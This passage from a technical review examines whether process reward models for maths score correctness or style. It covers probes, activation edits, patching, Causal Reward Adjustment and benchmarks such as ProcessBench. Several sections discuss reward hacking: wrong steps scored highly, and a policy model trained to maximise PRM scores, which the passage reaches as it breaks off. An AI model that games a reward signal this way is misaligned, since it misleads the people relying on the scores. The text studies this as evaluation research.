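Label errors would be the main obstacle, because selecting steps where the score and the label disagree also selects mislabelled steps. Suppose a data set has 10,000 correct steps and 1,000 incorrect ones, and the PRM gives high scores to 300 of the incorrect ones. If the labellers mistakenly marked 2% of the correct steps as incorrect, a good PRM would give high scores to those 200 steps too. Of the 500 apparent missed errors, 40% would then be correct steps, and a probe that recognized them as correct would be marked wrong. Someone would have to recheck the disputed steps by hand,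 which is feasible for a few hundred steps but not for the whole data set of Lightman and colleagues.

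## Interventions on a reward model's activations

Only an intervention can show how much a PRM's score depends on the information that a probe finds in its hidden states.

Suppose a hidden state has one direction for whether a step contains an error and another for whether its wording is polished, each with a value of 0 or 1. The PRM computes

$$r = \sigma(-0.2\cdot\text{error} + 2.0\cdot\text{polish})$$

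A probe can detect the error perfectly, but the information about the error barely affects the score. The table gives the score for each version of the pen step before and after a researcher sets one of the two values to 0.

| Version | Score | Error set to 0 | Polish set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, right | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Polished, wrong | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Plain, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
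| Plain, wrong | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The polished wrong step scores 0.86 and the plain right step 0.50. Removing the error from the polished wrong step changes its score by 0.02, while removing the polish changes it by 0.41, about 18 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the squeezing function flattens out near 1. It is better to compare effects before squeezing, because polish then counts ten times as much as an error in every row.

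Information can also go unused because it becomes available too late. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Validation Gap*, which studied ordinary language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They asked the models whether short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" were valid. The models relied heavily on a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. These heads responded to whether the two written totals matched.

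The check failed when both totals were wrong in the same way, so that Jane also had 16 apples. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart in only about 12% of pairs, but it always predicted the right sum when it had to complete the equation itself. A linear probe could read that sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the written numbers. Adding a hidden state from layer 22 to one in layer 1 raised accuracy by about 81 points.

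The tasks were sums of two single-digit numbers, and none of the models was a PRM. PRM training might cause later layers to use the computed sum, since this would help predict the labels, but no one appears to have tested this.

### Attribution through the scoring head

The cheapest way to estimate what a score depends on is to split it into contributions. With a linear head, the score before squeezing is $w \cdot h + b$. If an SAE rewrites $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, then feature $i$ contributes

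$$z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

In the example, polish adds 2.0 to the score of a polished step, and the error subtracts 0.2 from the score of a wrong one. The software library *reward-lens* also splits scores by parts of the network. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the hidden state, so the last hidden state, and therefore the score, is a sum of contributions from all of these parts.

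A feature can contribute a lot to every step's score without affecting which step ranks highest, for example by adding 3 to all of them. Researchers therefore compare a feature's contributions between two versions of a step.

Attribution also measures only a feature's direct contribution to the head's output. A formatting feature at layer 15 may point in a direction the head gives no weight and still change the score because layer 20 responds to it. For the features that Dontsov and colleagues found at layer 15 of 28, $w \cdot d_i$ would omit any effect they have through the computations of the remaining 13 layers.

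The formula works only with a linear head. *reward-lens* does not support nonlinear heads, so it may not work with the two-layer head of Zhang and colleagues' PRM. Many models also rescale the last hidden state before the head uses it, so increasing one contribution can shrink the others. The library's paper lists the SAE version of attribution as an experiment not yet run.

### Removing or adding a direction

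To test a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher can remove it from the hidden state or add more of it:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The rest of the model then runs as usual. Since almost any disturbance can change a score, researchers compare the edit with one of the same size in a random direction. Allchin did this with small reinforcement-learning agents and checked whether the agent's action changed as the edited state predicted. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) adds a simpler control, replacing an activation with itself. This should change nothing, so any effect means the code is faulty.

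Editing a random direction is a weak control. The hidden state in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size is typically about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.017, in magnitude. A random edit therefore barely changes the activation along the direction that a linear head uses. A stronger control is to edit a different meaningful feature that is about as active as the one being tested.

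The concept experiments in *reward-lens* show why these interventions are hard to interpret. The library finds a direction for a concept by comparing texts that show it with texts that don't, then adds the direction to the hidden state. In the outcome reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, adding one unit of "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77, and adding one unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. These concepts are nearly opposites, so their directions probably share something else that raises the reward. A comparison with a random direction would not reveal it.

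The effects also add little to what attribution shows. For all six concepts tested, the effect was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the head's weights. Adding $\alpha v$ directly to the input of a linear head must change the score by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, so the effect can be calculated without an experiment. An edit at an earlier layer is a better test because later layers can respond to it.

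A style confound can carry over from the probe to the intervention. Suppose the head gives errors a weight of 0 and polish a weight of 2.0, and a researcher fits a probe to data in which right steps are mostly polished. The probe's direction might be −0.8 for error and 0.6 for polish. Removing this direction from a polished right step changes its error value from 0 to 0.48 and its polish from 1 to 0.64, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.78. The whole drop comes from the lost polish, but the researcher could mistake it for evidence that the score depends on correctness. To avoid this confound, the direction has to come from data in which right and wrong steps are equally polished.

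A small effect is ambiguous too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. Similarly, a PRM might hold two copies of an error signal and use whichever is stronger. A researcher who removed only one copy would see no change in the score and could wrongly conclude that the signal has no role, whereas removing both would change the score.

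An intervention can have a large effect because it creates a hidden state that never occurs in practice. If a feature's activation lies between 8 and 12 in every real step, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input unlike anything in training. The score may then change because the computation has broken down. Replacing the activation with a typical value is safer. *reward-lens* can also flag edited states that lie far from normal ones, using a distance that accounts for how much the states usually vary in each direction.

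### Patching between two versions of a step

Activation patching takes the replacement from another real text. The researcher runs the PRM on "12 × 3 = 36. Total £36." and saves its hidden states, then runs it on "12 × 3 = 38. Total £38." A third run repeats the wrong version with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the right version. The share of the score difference that this restores is

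$$\frac{r_{\text{patched}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the wrong step scores 0.3, the right step 0.9 and the patched run 0.75, the patch restores 0.45 of the 0.60 difference, or 75%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this fraction can exceed 1 when a patch overshoots, or fall below 0 when it pushes the model the other way.

Some patches always restore the whole difference in score. Replacing the last-layer hidden state at the end of the step does this because the head computes the score from that state alone. Replacing the input vectors of both totals also does it, since that is equivalent to correcting the text. The patches between these extremes are informative because they show where the difference between 36 and 38 becomes a difference in score.

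Some patches cannot have any effect, whatever the patched hidden state contains. In the language model Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information that earlier layers computed about previous tokens. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* points out that, from layer 23 onward, later computation does not use the hidden state of any token except the last, so patching the others there changes nothing.

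A successful patch still doesn't show that the state encodes correctness, because the two versions also differ in the number they contain. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the general point that the altered prompt essentially defines the task under study. A second arithmetic problem can separate the two explanations. If 19 pens cost £2 each, a correct step gives the total as £38. Patching the hidden state from that step into the wrong step about the 12 pens should raise the wrong step's score if the state carries a general signal of correctness, but not if it carries only the number 38.

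*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses controls of this kind to study false statements by language models. One control tests whether a correct-looking state from elsewhere works as well as the matching one, and another tests whether any different state has the same effect. In a PRM, researchers can use the same procedure to measure the influence of style by patching between plain and polished versions of the same correct step. Comparing the result with the effect of patching 36 for 38 would show which difference affects the score more.

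### When attribution and patching disagree

*reward-lens* compares attribution with patching in two outcome reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, which makes 64 parts in total. For one pair of responses per quality, the study ranked the parts by their contribution to the reward (attribution) and by the effect of patching their activations from the worse response into the better one. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

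| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

Attribution did not predict the effect of patching. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed most, at 5.6 reward units, but patching the last few MLPs had almost no effect, whereas patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3 units. According to the paper, parallel paths compensate for a patched late MLP, but nothing can compensate for damage to an early layer.

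That explanation can't account for the last MLP, which has no layer after it to compensate. Swapping its output at the final token should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. The reason may instead be that the library copies activations only over positions that both responses have. If the better response is longer, its final token keeps its own activation, so patching the last MLP cannot affect the reward.

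Copying activations by position may also explain the very large early effect. It replaces one word's activation with that of a different word, which probably disrupts everything that follows. The resulting change of 30.3 units is nearly five times the average difference of 6.4 between the two responses in a helpfulness pair. The result is therefore weak evidence that attribution itself is misleading, especially since it rests on one pair per quality.

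Matched steps such as "12 × 3 = 36" and "12 × 3 = 38" avoid both problems because they normally have the same number of tokens and differ at only one place. *reward-lens* can score individual steps but does not yet detect step boundaries or attribute scores to steps, so a researcher would have to add both features for a PRM.

### Causal Reward Adjustment

*Causal Reward Adjustment* intervenes directly on two PRMs, the Math-Shepherd PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, in an attempt to correct their scores without retraining them. The researchers trained an SAE for each layer on more than 190,000 solution steps. They labeled wrong steps that had received high scores "reward hacking" and all other steps "normal", then compared the two groups.

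They kept the features whose average activation differed between the groups by more than four standard errors. Only about two in 32,768 unrelated features would pass that threshold by chance. To adjust a step's score, they set the selected features to a series of values, rebuilt the hidden state from the SAE each time, and ran the rest of the PRM. The adjusted score is the average of the results, weighted by how often each value occurs in the data:

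$$\hat{r}(x) = \sum_z r(x, z)\,P(z)$$

The adjusted scores guided a search that kept the four best partial solutions at each step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the original and adjusted scores.

| Model writing the solutions | PRM | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
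| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. Keeping only two partial solutions gave almost the same gains. The smallest differences could easily be noise, but the consistency suggests a real improvement.

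As a control, the researchers edited randomly chosen features in the same way. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and left the scores of normal steps largely unchanged, while editing random features had almost no effect on either group. Both edits replaced the hidden state with an SAE reconstruction, so reconstruction errors alone probably don't explain the drop. The researchers report this control only for scores, so it doesn't show how editing random features would affect accuracy.

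The comparison group makes it hard to tell what the selected features represent. Every reward-hacking step is wrong, and the normal group includes all the right steps, so a feature that detects errors could pass the selection. A PRM that used such a feature properly would lower the score when the feature was active, so averaging over the feature's values would raise the scores of wrong steps. Those scores fell instead, so error detectors probably didn't dominate the selection.

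Features that encode a high score could also pass, because every reward-hacking step has a high score. Averaging over their values would pull all scores towards the middle. The scores of reward-hacking steps would fall, while the normal group mixes high and low scores, so its average might not change. This matches the reported pattern, but a uniform pull would leave the ranking of steps unchanged, so it wouldn't explain the better accuracy. Comparing the wrong steps with right steps that scored equally high would remove the problem.

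The SAEs and labels also raise doubts. In the only layer whose training the paper shows, about 3,600 features remained active on average, compared with about 60 in the SAEs of Dontsov and colleagues. With so many active at once, any single feature is unlikely to have a clear meaning. The paper also gives two extra examples of reward hacking, but both solutions are correct as printed. In one, the product of three roots is both $-a/8$ and 32, so the solution's answer of $a = -256$ is correct. If the hand labels contain similar mistakes, some of the selected features may reflect them.

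### Style as a cause of the score

The paper derives its averaging formula from backdoor adjustment, a method for removing the effect of a confound. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to young patients, who recover more often anyway. A researcher can compare treated and untreated patients within each age group, then average the differences across groups. This works because each age group contains both treated and untreated patients.

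*Causal Reward Adjustment* replaces the drug with the text of a solution and age with style. The formula then requires the expected label of the same text in each style. But changing a text's style changes the text. "12 × 3 = 38. Total £38." is always plain, and a polished version would be a different text. Data can't supply the label for the other style, so the method has to simulate it by editing activations.

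The formula can't guarantee that the simulation is accurate. A researcher could check it by writing a polished version of the step and comparing the PRM's score for it with the score of the plain step after the edit. If the two scores differ greatly, the edit has either changed something besides style or changed style only partly.

If labellers favour polished steps, the labels themselves are biased, and a PRM that predicts them perfectly will share the bias. Calling this confounding is also wrong, because once the text is known, its style is known too, and no variation in style remains to adjust for. The averaging instead estimates what score a step would get if its style-related features had typical values.

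Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) describe such an edit better in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. In their account, the text affects the score partly through neurons that track style, and the researcher holds those neurons at fixed values. In two outcome reward models, they selected neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the question. They replaced these neurons' activations with medians, which worked better than zeros.

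On comparisons where the worse response had the more attractive style, the edit raised the accuracy of the smaller model, GRM, from 45.7% to 47.6% but lowered that of FsfairX from 49.8% to 49.0%. The edit changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons but only 0.085% of FsfairX's, which may explain the difference. Both models still scored the worse response higher in more than half of these comparisons, so style probably also affects their scores through neurons that the edit did not change.

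### What better accuracy implies

In the two-direction example, averaging each step's score over the polished and plain settings, with equal weights, can correct the ranking. The polished wrong step then scores (0.86 + 0.45)/2, or about 0.65, and the plain right step scores (0.50 + 0.88)/2, or 0.69, so the right step ranks first. This works because the score contains a weak error signal that polish had outweighed. If the weight on errors were 0, both steps would score 0.69 and averaging could not separate them.

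The accuracy gains in *Causal Reward Adjustment* could come from a correctness signal in the PRM, but another surface feature could also produce them. Suppose the PRM has no information about whether a calculation is right but gives slightly higher scores to steps that state their units, which correct steps do more often. Once polish no longer dominates the score, units decide the ranking, and the search solves more problems.

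The hand labels may also have contributed. The researchers used them to decide which features to neutralize, so the adjusted scores reflect information about wrong steps that the PRM may not have contained. Fitting a new scoring head to the same labels would show how much accuracy the labels alone can add.

Comparing scores on matched steps would test the adjustment more clearly than measuring final accuracy. If the adjustment removes the influence of style and keeps that of correctness, the scores of plain and polished versions of a step should move closer together, and replacing 36 with 38 should still lower the score.

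## Behavioural tests of error localization and of sensitivity to style

In behavioural tests, researchers study how a PRM's scores respond to text, without examining its hidden states. Some tests measure how often the scores identify the first wrong step. In others, researchers change only the style or only the mathematics of a solution and measure how much the score changes.

### From scores to a predicted error

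A PRM gives each step a score, so researchers need a rule for turning the scores into a predicted error. They usually pick the first step whose score falls below a threshold, which Gan and colleagues, for example, set at 0.5. If no score falls below the threshold, they predict that the solution has no errors.

One solution to the earlier problem about the change from £50 for 12 pens at £3 each sets out the calculation in step 1, wrongly puts the total at £38 in step 2, and subtracts to get £12 in step 3. The table shows the result of applying the rule to three imaginary PRMs.

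| PRM | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Predicted first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.22 | Step 2 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.22 | Step 3 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | None |

Only PRM A is right. PRM B rejects the solution but gets no credit, because its score falls one step too late. PRM C's scores might be accurate estimates of the probability of success, if most continuations would correct the total. With a threshold of 0.3, even PRM A would fail, because its first score below 0.3 is at step 3. The test result therefore depends on both the scores and the threshold, so a PRM that ranks steps well can still do badly.

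*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of error localization. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four data sets, ranging from grade-school questions (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked it as error-free.

A PRM gets two accuracies. $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which it picks exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{flawless}}$ is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

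$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{flawless}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{flawless}}}$$

If a PRM locates the error in 6 of 10 flawed solutions and passes 9 of 10 flawless ones, its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.72. A PRM that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0 on flawed solutions and 1 on flawless ones, so its F1 is 0 even though the two accuracies average 0.5.

### What ProcessBench controls

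ProcessBench rules out some of the confounds that affect probes. In a flawed solution, the wrong step and the right steps before it come from the same writer and address the same problem, so a PRM can't locate the error by recognizing a hard problem or a weak writer.

Zheng and colleagues also removed a formatting cue. The twelve language models that wrote the solutions split them into paragraphs very differently, so the researchers deleted all line breaks and had another language model divide each solution into steps.

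Cues that vary within a solution could still reveal the error. A wrong step might be longer or more hesitant than the steps before it. Errors also tend to come early, mostly in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH. The flawless solutions are less well controlled, because they answer different problems from the flawed ones and are slightly shorter (on Omni-MATH, an average of 7.4 steps compared with 8.6).

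The labels are probably cleaner than those in most training data, but the labelling process also made the test easier. The researchers started with three experts per solution, added up to two more if those three disagreed about the location of the error, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions, presumably including many with the subtlest errors. The first three experts had agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

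### Scores on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues tested many open PRMs in January 2025. The table gives both accuracies, in per cent, for two of the four data sets and the F1 averaged over all four. Zhang and colleagues trained the "human labels" PRM on the step labels of Lightman and colleagues. For comparison, they also prompted o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, to critique each step.

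| Model | MATH, flawed | MATH, flawless | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, flawless | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 18.0 | 82.0 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 43.8 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Human labels, 7B | 48.0 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 86.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0 | 90.4 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.2 | 88.2 | 64.8 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
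| o1-mini | 83.5 | 95.1 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

A random guess would locate the error about 15% of the time in a flawed MATH solution of average length (6.8 steps). Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates it 68% of the time, so its scores must depend on something that distinguishes the wrong step from its neighbours. The Math-Shepherd PRM, at 18%, barely improves on the random guess, although a guesser that always names a step would wrongly report an error in every flawless solution.

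Newer results have not changed the overall findings much. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues reported that their PRM, which tracks whether a solution still contains an unresolved error, beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result in their comparison, which they attributed to its additional step labels.

The choice of training labels has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues made two sets of labels for the same 860,000 solutions and trained one PRM on each set. The table shows the percentage of flawless solutions that each PRM passed.

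| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 91.2 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| Language model as judge | 99.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.4 |

The PRM trained on continuations rejected more than half of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. This fits the idea that its scores reflect difficulty, since even correct steps have a low success probability on a hard problem. The style of olympiad solutions is unlikely to be the cause, because the other PRM trained on the same text and does not have this problem.

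### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

Some flawed solutions still reach the right answer, for example because two errors cancel out. They make up 3.5% of the solutions with right answers in ProcessBench's GSM8K part and 51.8% in its Omni-MATH part. Zhang and colleagues tested how often PRMs locate the error in these solutions. Apart from their two released models, every open PRM they tested averaged below 50%. The Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 13.9%, Skywork's 7B PRM 27.8%, and the PRM trained on human labels 38.2%.

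Their own models averaged 53.9% and 58.1%. These averages give the four data sets equal weight, although only 7 of the 521 solutions come from GSM8K. Weighting every solution equally raises the averages to about 56% and 66%.

The same PRMs also miss many errors that lead to wrong answers, so their low detection rates on flawed solutions with right answers don't by themselves show that a right answer makes PRMs more likely to miss an error. The table combines the published results for MATH to separate the two cases, and shows the percentage of errors each PRM located.

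| PRM | Wrong final answer (500 solutions) | Right final answer (94 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 19.0 | 12.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 47.0 | 26.6 |
| Human labels, 7B | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Skywork's PRM is much worse at locating errors when the final answer is right, while the last two PRMs do equally well whether it is right or wrong. The likely reason is the training target. Skywork's PRM estimates the probability of success, and when the writer reached the right answer despite an error, other continuations from that error often do too. The answer itself can't influence the score of an error several steps earlier, because the PRM scores each step before it processes later ones. If the errors in solutions with right answers were simply subtler, the last two PRMs should also have missed more of them. On the two olympiad data sets, however,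 Skywork's PRM locates fewer than 20% of errors whether the answer is right or wrong, and the gap shrinks to 5 points or less.

Some PRMs seem to give unusual weight to the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues scored complete solutions, the last step, which usually contains the answer, got the lowest score in more than 40% of cases for the Math-Shepherd PRM, Skywork's 7B PRM and two others. They conclude that these models have drifted towards judging outcomes. But a PRM that estimates the probability of success could show the same pattern without any drift, since a wrong answer at the end leaves no chance of recovery.

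A PRM can help to select right answers while being poor at locating errors. When three PRMs trained on different labels were used to choose the best of several finished solutions, the one trained on continuations had the highest average accuracy (65.9%) and the one trained on human labels had the lowest (64.9%). On ProcessBench, which tests error localization, the order was reversed, with F1 scores of 40.1 and 56.5.

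### Errors written into correct solutions

ProcessBench uses errors that language models made on their own. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead uses errors that GPT-4o wrote into correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' data. This allows separate tests of nine categories of error, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements made with great confidence. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps.

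The overall score combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for incorrect ones. Random labels scored 50 and people scored 83.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5, its 72B version 68.2, and the Math-Shepherd PRM 47.0. The best general language models, o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini answered only 394 of the cases.

PRMs err in different ways, which averages of this kind don't show. ReasonEval-7B, another open PRM, accepted 95.5% of right steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and caught 58.2%. Skywork's 7B PRM appears to have the opposite bias, accepting 30.1% of right steps and catching 79.7% of wrong ones, but the paper gives the model's overall score as 65.1 in one place and 36.2 in another, so these figures need checking.

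Of the error types, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored highest on false statements made with confidence, at 78.5, compared with 67.3 for contradictions between steps and 57.6 for missing conditions. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored 47.7 on confident errors, close to its overall result. These scores are some evidence against the idea that confident wording hides errors from PRMs, since confident errors would then be among the hardest to catch.

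Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest on redundant steps, at 49.0. Song and colleagues count this as a weakness, but a redundant step can be true, so a PRM designed to score only step correctness should accept it and would therefore do badly in this category.

GPT-4o wrote the errors and a different model wrote the original solutions, so a wrong step may differ from its neighbours in style as well as in content, which could confound the results. The researchers checked 10% of the cases by hand and judged over 92% of the changes correct, but a person may overlook stylistic traces that a language model detects easily. In the study of reward-model instability described earlier, a detector did much better on text that GPT-4o had reworded than on text from Claude, which shows that such traces exist.

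The Math-Shepherd PRM and ReasonEval-7B were better at catching errors that came later in the solution, while the proprietary language models performed about equally well at all positions. The PRMs might use position as a cue, or they might benefit from more context.

### Reasoning traces and data analysis

In reasoning traces, a solution may go wrong and then correct itself. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues described earlier, PRMs accepted fewer right-answer solutions when these contained corrected errors. The acceptance rate of Skywork's PRM fell from 93% to 59%. The Math-Shepherd PRM's rate fell more, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell less, to 88%. The test measures only whether a PRM accepts a whole solution, so it can't distinguish a PRM that overlooks an error from one that lowers its score at the error and raises it after the correction.

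The same researchers also tested single steps in 800 solutions. In the table, recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepted, and precision is the share of accepted steps that were correct.

| PRM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 0.936 | 0.351 |
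| PRM of Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.806 |

A PRM that accepted every step would get roughly the results in the first row if 61% of the steps were right. If that is the true share, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted nearly nine in ten of the wrong steps. Its 88% on self-correcting solutions would then come mostly from overlooking errors rather than from recognizing that later steps had corrected them.

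That seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' results, in which the same PRM was good at finding wrong sentences in reasoning traces. Their measure depends only on how the PRM ranks sentences, whereas precision and recall depend on a cutoff. The PRM may score wrong steps in a trace lower than right ones but still score most of the wrong steps above the cutoff. The two studies also used different solutions and labels, so the cutoff may be only part of the explanation.

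Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested PRMs further from their training data by having them score AI agents that analyse data. At each step, the agent writes code, runs it and receives the output. Sometimes the agent guesses a column name that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then looks up the right name. PRMs tended to give such steps low scores even when the agent later reached the right answer.

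The researchers also describe silent errors, in which the code runs normally but gives a wrong result. In their example, an agent claims to have drawn a 5.5-kilometre zone around proposed roads on a map. The program reports that it saved the image, but the zone is missing from the map, and the PRM marks the step as correct.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that PRMs react to the appearance of an error message rather than to the error itself. The step with the wrong column name contains a mistake, so a low score is right if the target is step correctness. In the map example, the image shows that the zone is missing, but a text-only PRM can't inspect images. The other evidence that PRMs miss silent errors is indirect. A prompted language model selected better solutions when it could run code to check them, but this doesn't measure how many silent errors PRMs miss.

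Qiu and colleagues had PRMs choose among 4, 8 or 16 attempts at tasks from DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's choices fell from 29.6% with 4 attempts to 26.9% with 8 and 24.0% with 16, while the accuracy of majority voting rose from 34.7% to 38.0%. The PRM must tend to give its highest scores on these tasks to wrong solutions, since noise alone would not make its choices steadily worse as the number of attempts grew. Perhaps it favours attempts that trigger no error messages, in which the agent has explored the data less.

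### Changing the style or the logic alone

Benchmarks of natural errors can't fully separate style from correctness, because both may change at the step with the error. *Reward Under Attack* changes them one at a time. The researchers took solutions from ProcessBench, had GPT-4o edit either the solution or the question, and compared the PRMs' scores before and after. They used the last step's score for Skywork's 7B PRM, which estimates success probability, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

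| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Replace the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

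The first four edits, which preserve the mathematics, barely changed the scores. Changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect on both PRMs, although an unfounded assumption lowered the scores of Qwen's PRM almost as much. The paper's conclusion that PRMs are "fluency detectors" fits these results poorly, because a fluency detector's scores should depend on the wording and not change when a number does.

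Style may still matter more than the small effects of wording suggest. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and Qwen's PRM lost 0.85 on average when the numbers changed, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the reworded solutions started equally high, the squeezing function would hide much of the effect. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 is a drop of 0.7 before squeezing. The same drop would take a borderline step from 0.50 to 0.33, which the usual threshold would classify as an error.

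Starting from high-scoring solutions also leaves out the most informative case, a wrong step in polished wording, such as the polished version of "12 × 3 = 38". Rewording a correct step shows whether a different style lowers its score, but not whether polish can raise the score of a wrong step.

The edits were also fairly mild. In the paper's example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together", and the equation stays the same. Most of the formatting features that Dontsov and colleagues found respond to things these edits don't change, such as indentation and unusual characters, so the edits don't test whether the score depends on those features.

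The checking procedure may have further reduced the measured effect. The researchers inspected pairs by hand only if the score had changed by more than 0.5, and they excluded any faulty pairs they found. For the rewordings, this could remove only large changes from the average.

The researchers changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution. In one example, a walk to work becomes 8 miles instead of 3, while the solution still uses 3. A PRM can detect this mismatch without checking any arithmetic, because the solution uses a number that isn't in the question. The drop of 0.85 shows that Qwen's PRM responds to content, but not that it would detect an incorrect multiplication.

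Removing the question lowered the score of Qwen's PRM by only 0.07. Without a question, nothing contradicts the solution, but nothing supports its starting numbers either. The PRM therefore seems to penalize contradictions more than missing support. This agrees with a finding that *Reward Under Attack* cites from an earlier paper by Xu and colleagues, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), that PRMs often rely on shallow consistency cues. A PRM that checks consistency is responding to more than style, since it would catch a changed price, but it could still accept a solution that gets a wrong total of £38 and uses it throughout.

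Skywork's smaller score drops have different explanations. An unfounded assumption that the solution never uses may hardly affect the chance of reaching the right answer, so a drop of 0.15 could be accurate if the model estimates the probability of success. Changed numbers make the final answer wrong in nearly every case, so a drop of only 0.45 is a failure unless many of the original solutions already had low scores.

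The results for replaced questions are unreliable because the paper's table and text conflict. In the table, the mean drop is larger for Qwen's PRM (0.32) than for Skywork's (0.20). But according to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalizes mismatched questions, with most changes near −0.8, while Qwen's scores hardly move. A distribution centred near −0.8 would not normally have a mean of −0.20. The text also describes Qwen's PRM as missing many unfounded assumptions, but a mean drop of 0.78 means that at most about 22% of its scores stayed unchanged.

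### Training a model to please a PRM

A PRM that ignores style in ordinary solutions may still reward it when a model is trained to maximize the PRM's scores. Reinforcement learning lets the model try many ways of writing and reinforces those that score highest. *Reward Under Attack* trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with PRM scores as the only reward.

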